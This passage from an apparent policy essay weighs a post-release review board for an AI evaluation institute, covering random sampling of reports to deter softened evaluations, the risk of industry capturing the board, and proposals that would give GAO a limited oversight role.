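A board that reviewed reports after release would take no time away from testing, and it wouldn't have to read every report. Suppose an institute completes 30 evaluations in a year and softens three of them. A board that examined six at random would have about a 50% chance of picking at least one of the three, and examining ten would raise the chance to about 72%. Officials wouldn't know which reports the board would choose, so they would risk being caught every time they softened one. However, the board's criticism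 would arrive too late to affect the release of that model. This delay matters for a model that could help someone make a weapon, so the board might need a way to review a few urgent cases early.

The last objection is that companies could capture the board too. It is the hardest to answer because a captured board can lend credibility to a captured institute. The damage depends on the board's powers. Developers who captured a governing board like FINRA's would control the tests, the budget and the choice of chief executive. If the board could only read documents and publish its opinion, capturing it would gain them its silence or praise. The public would lose a warning, but the institute's testers could carry on as before, and another overseer could still review the same drafts.

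Three of the American plans would give part of the oversight job to GAO, which is appealing because GAO already exists and has the powers it needs. Nobody would have to build a new body or find members for it. But the plans give GAO a limited role. The Federation of American Scientists would have it do one review, in the third year, and Americans for Responsible Innovation would have it do one before the law expired in the ninth. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have it report every year, but only on the verifiers, not on the officials who license them.
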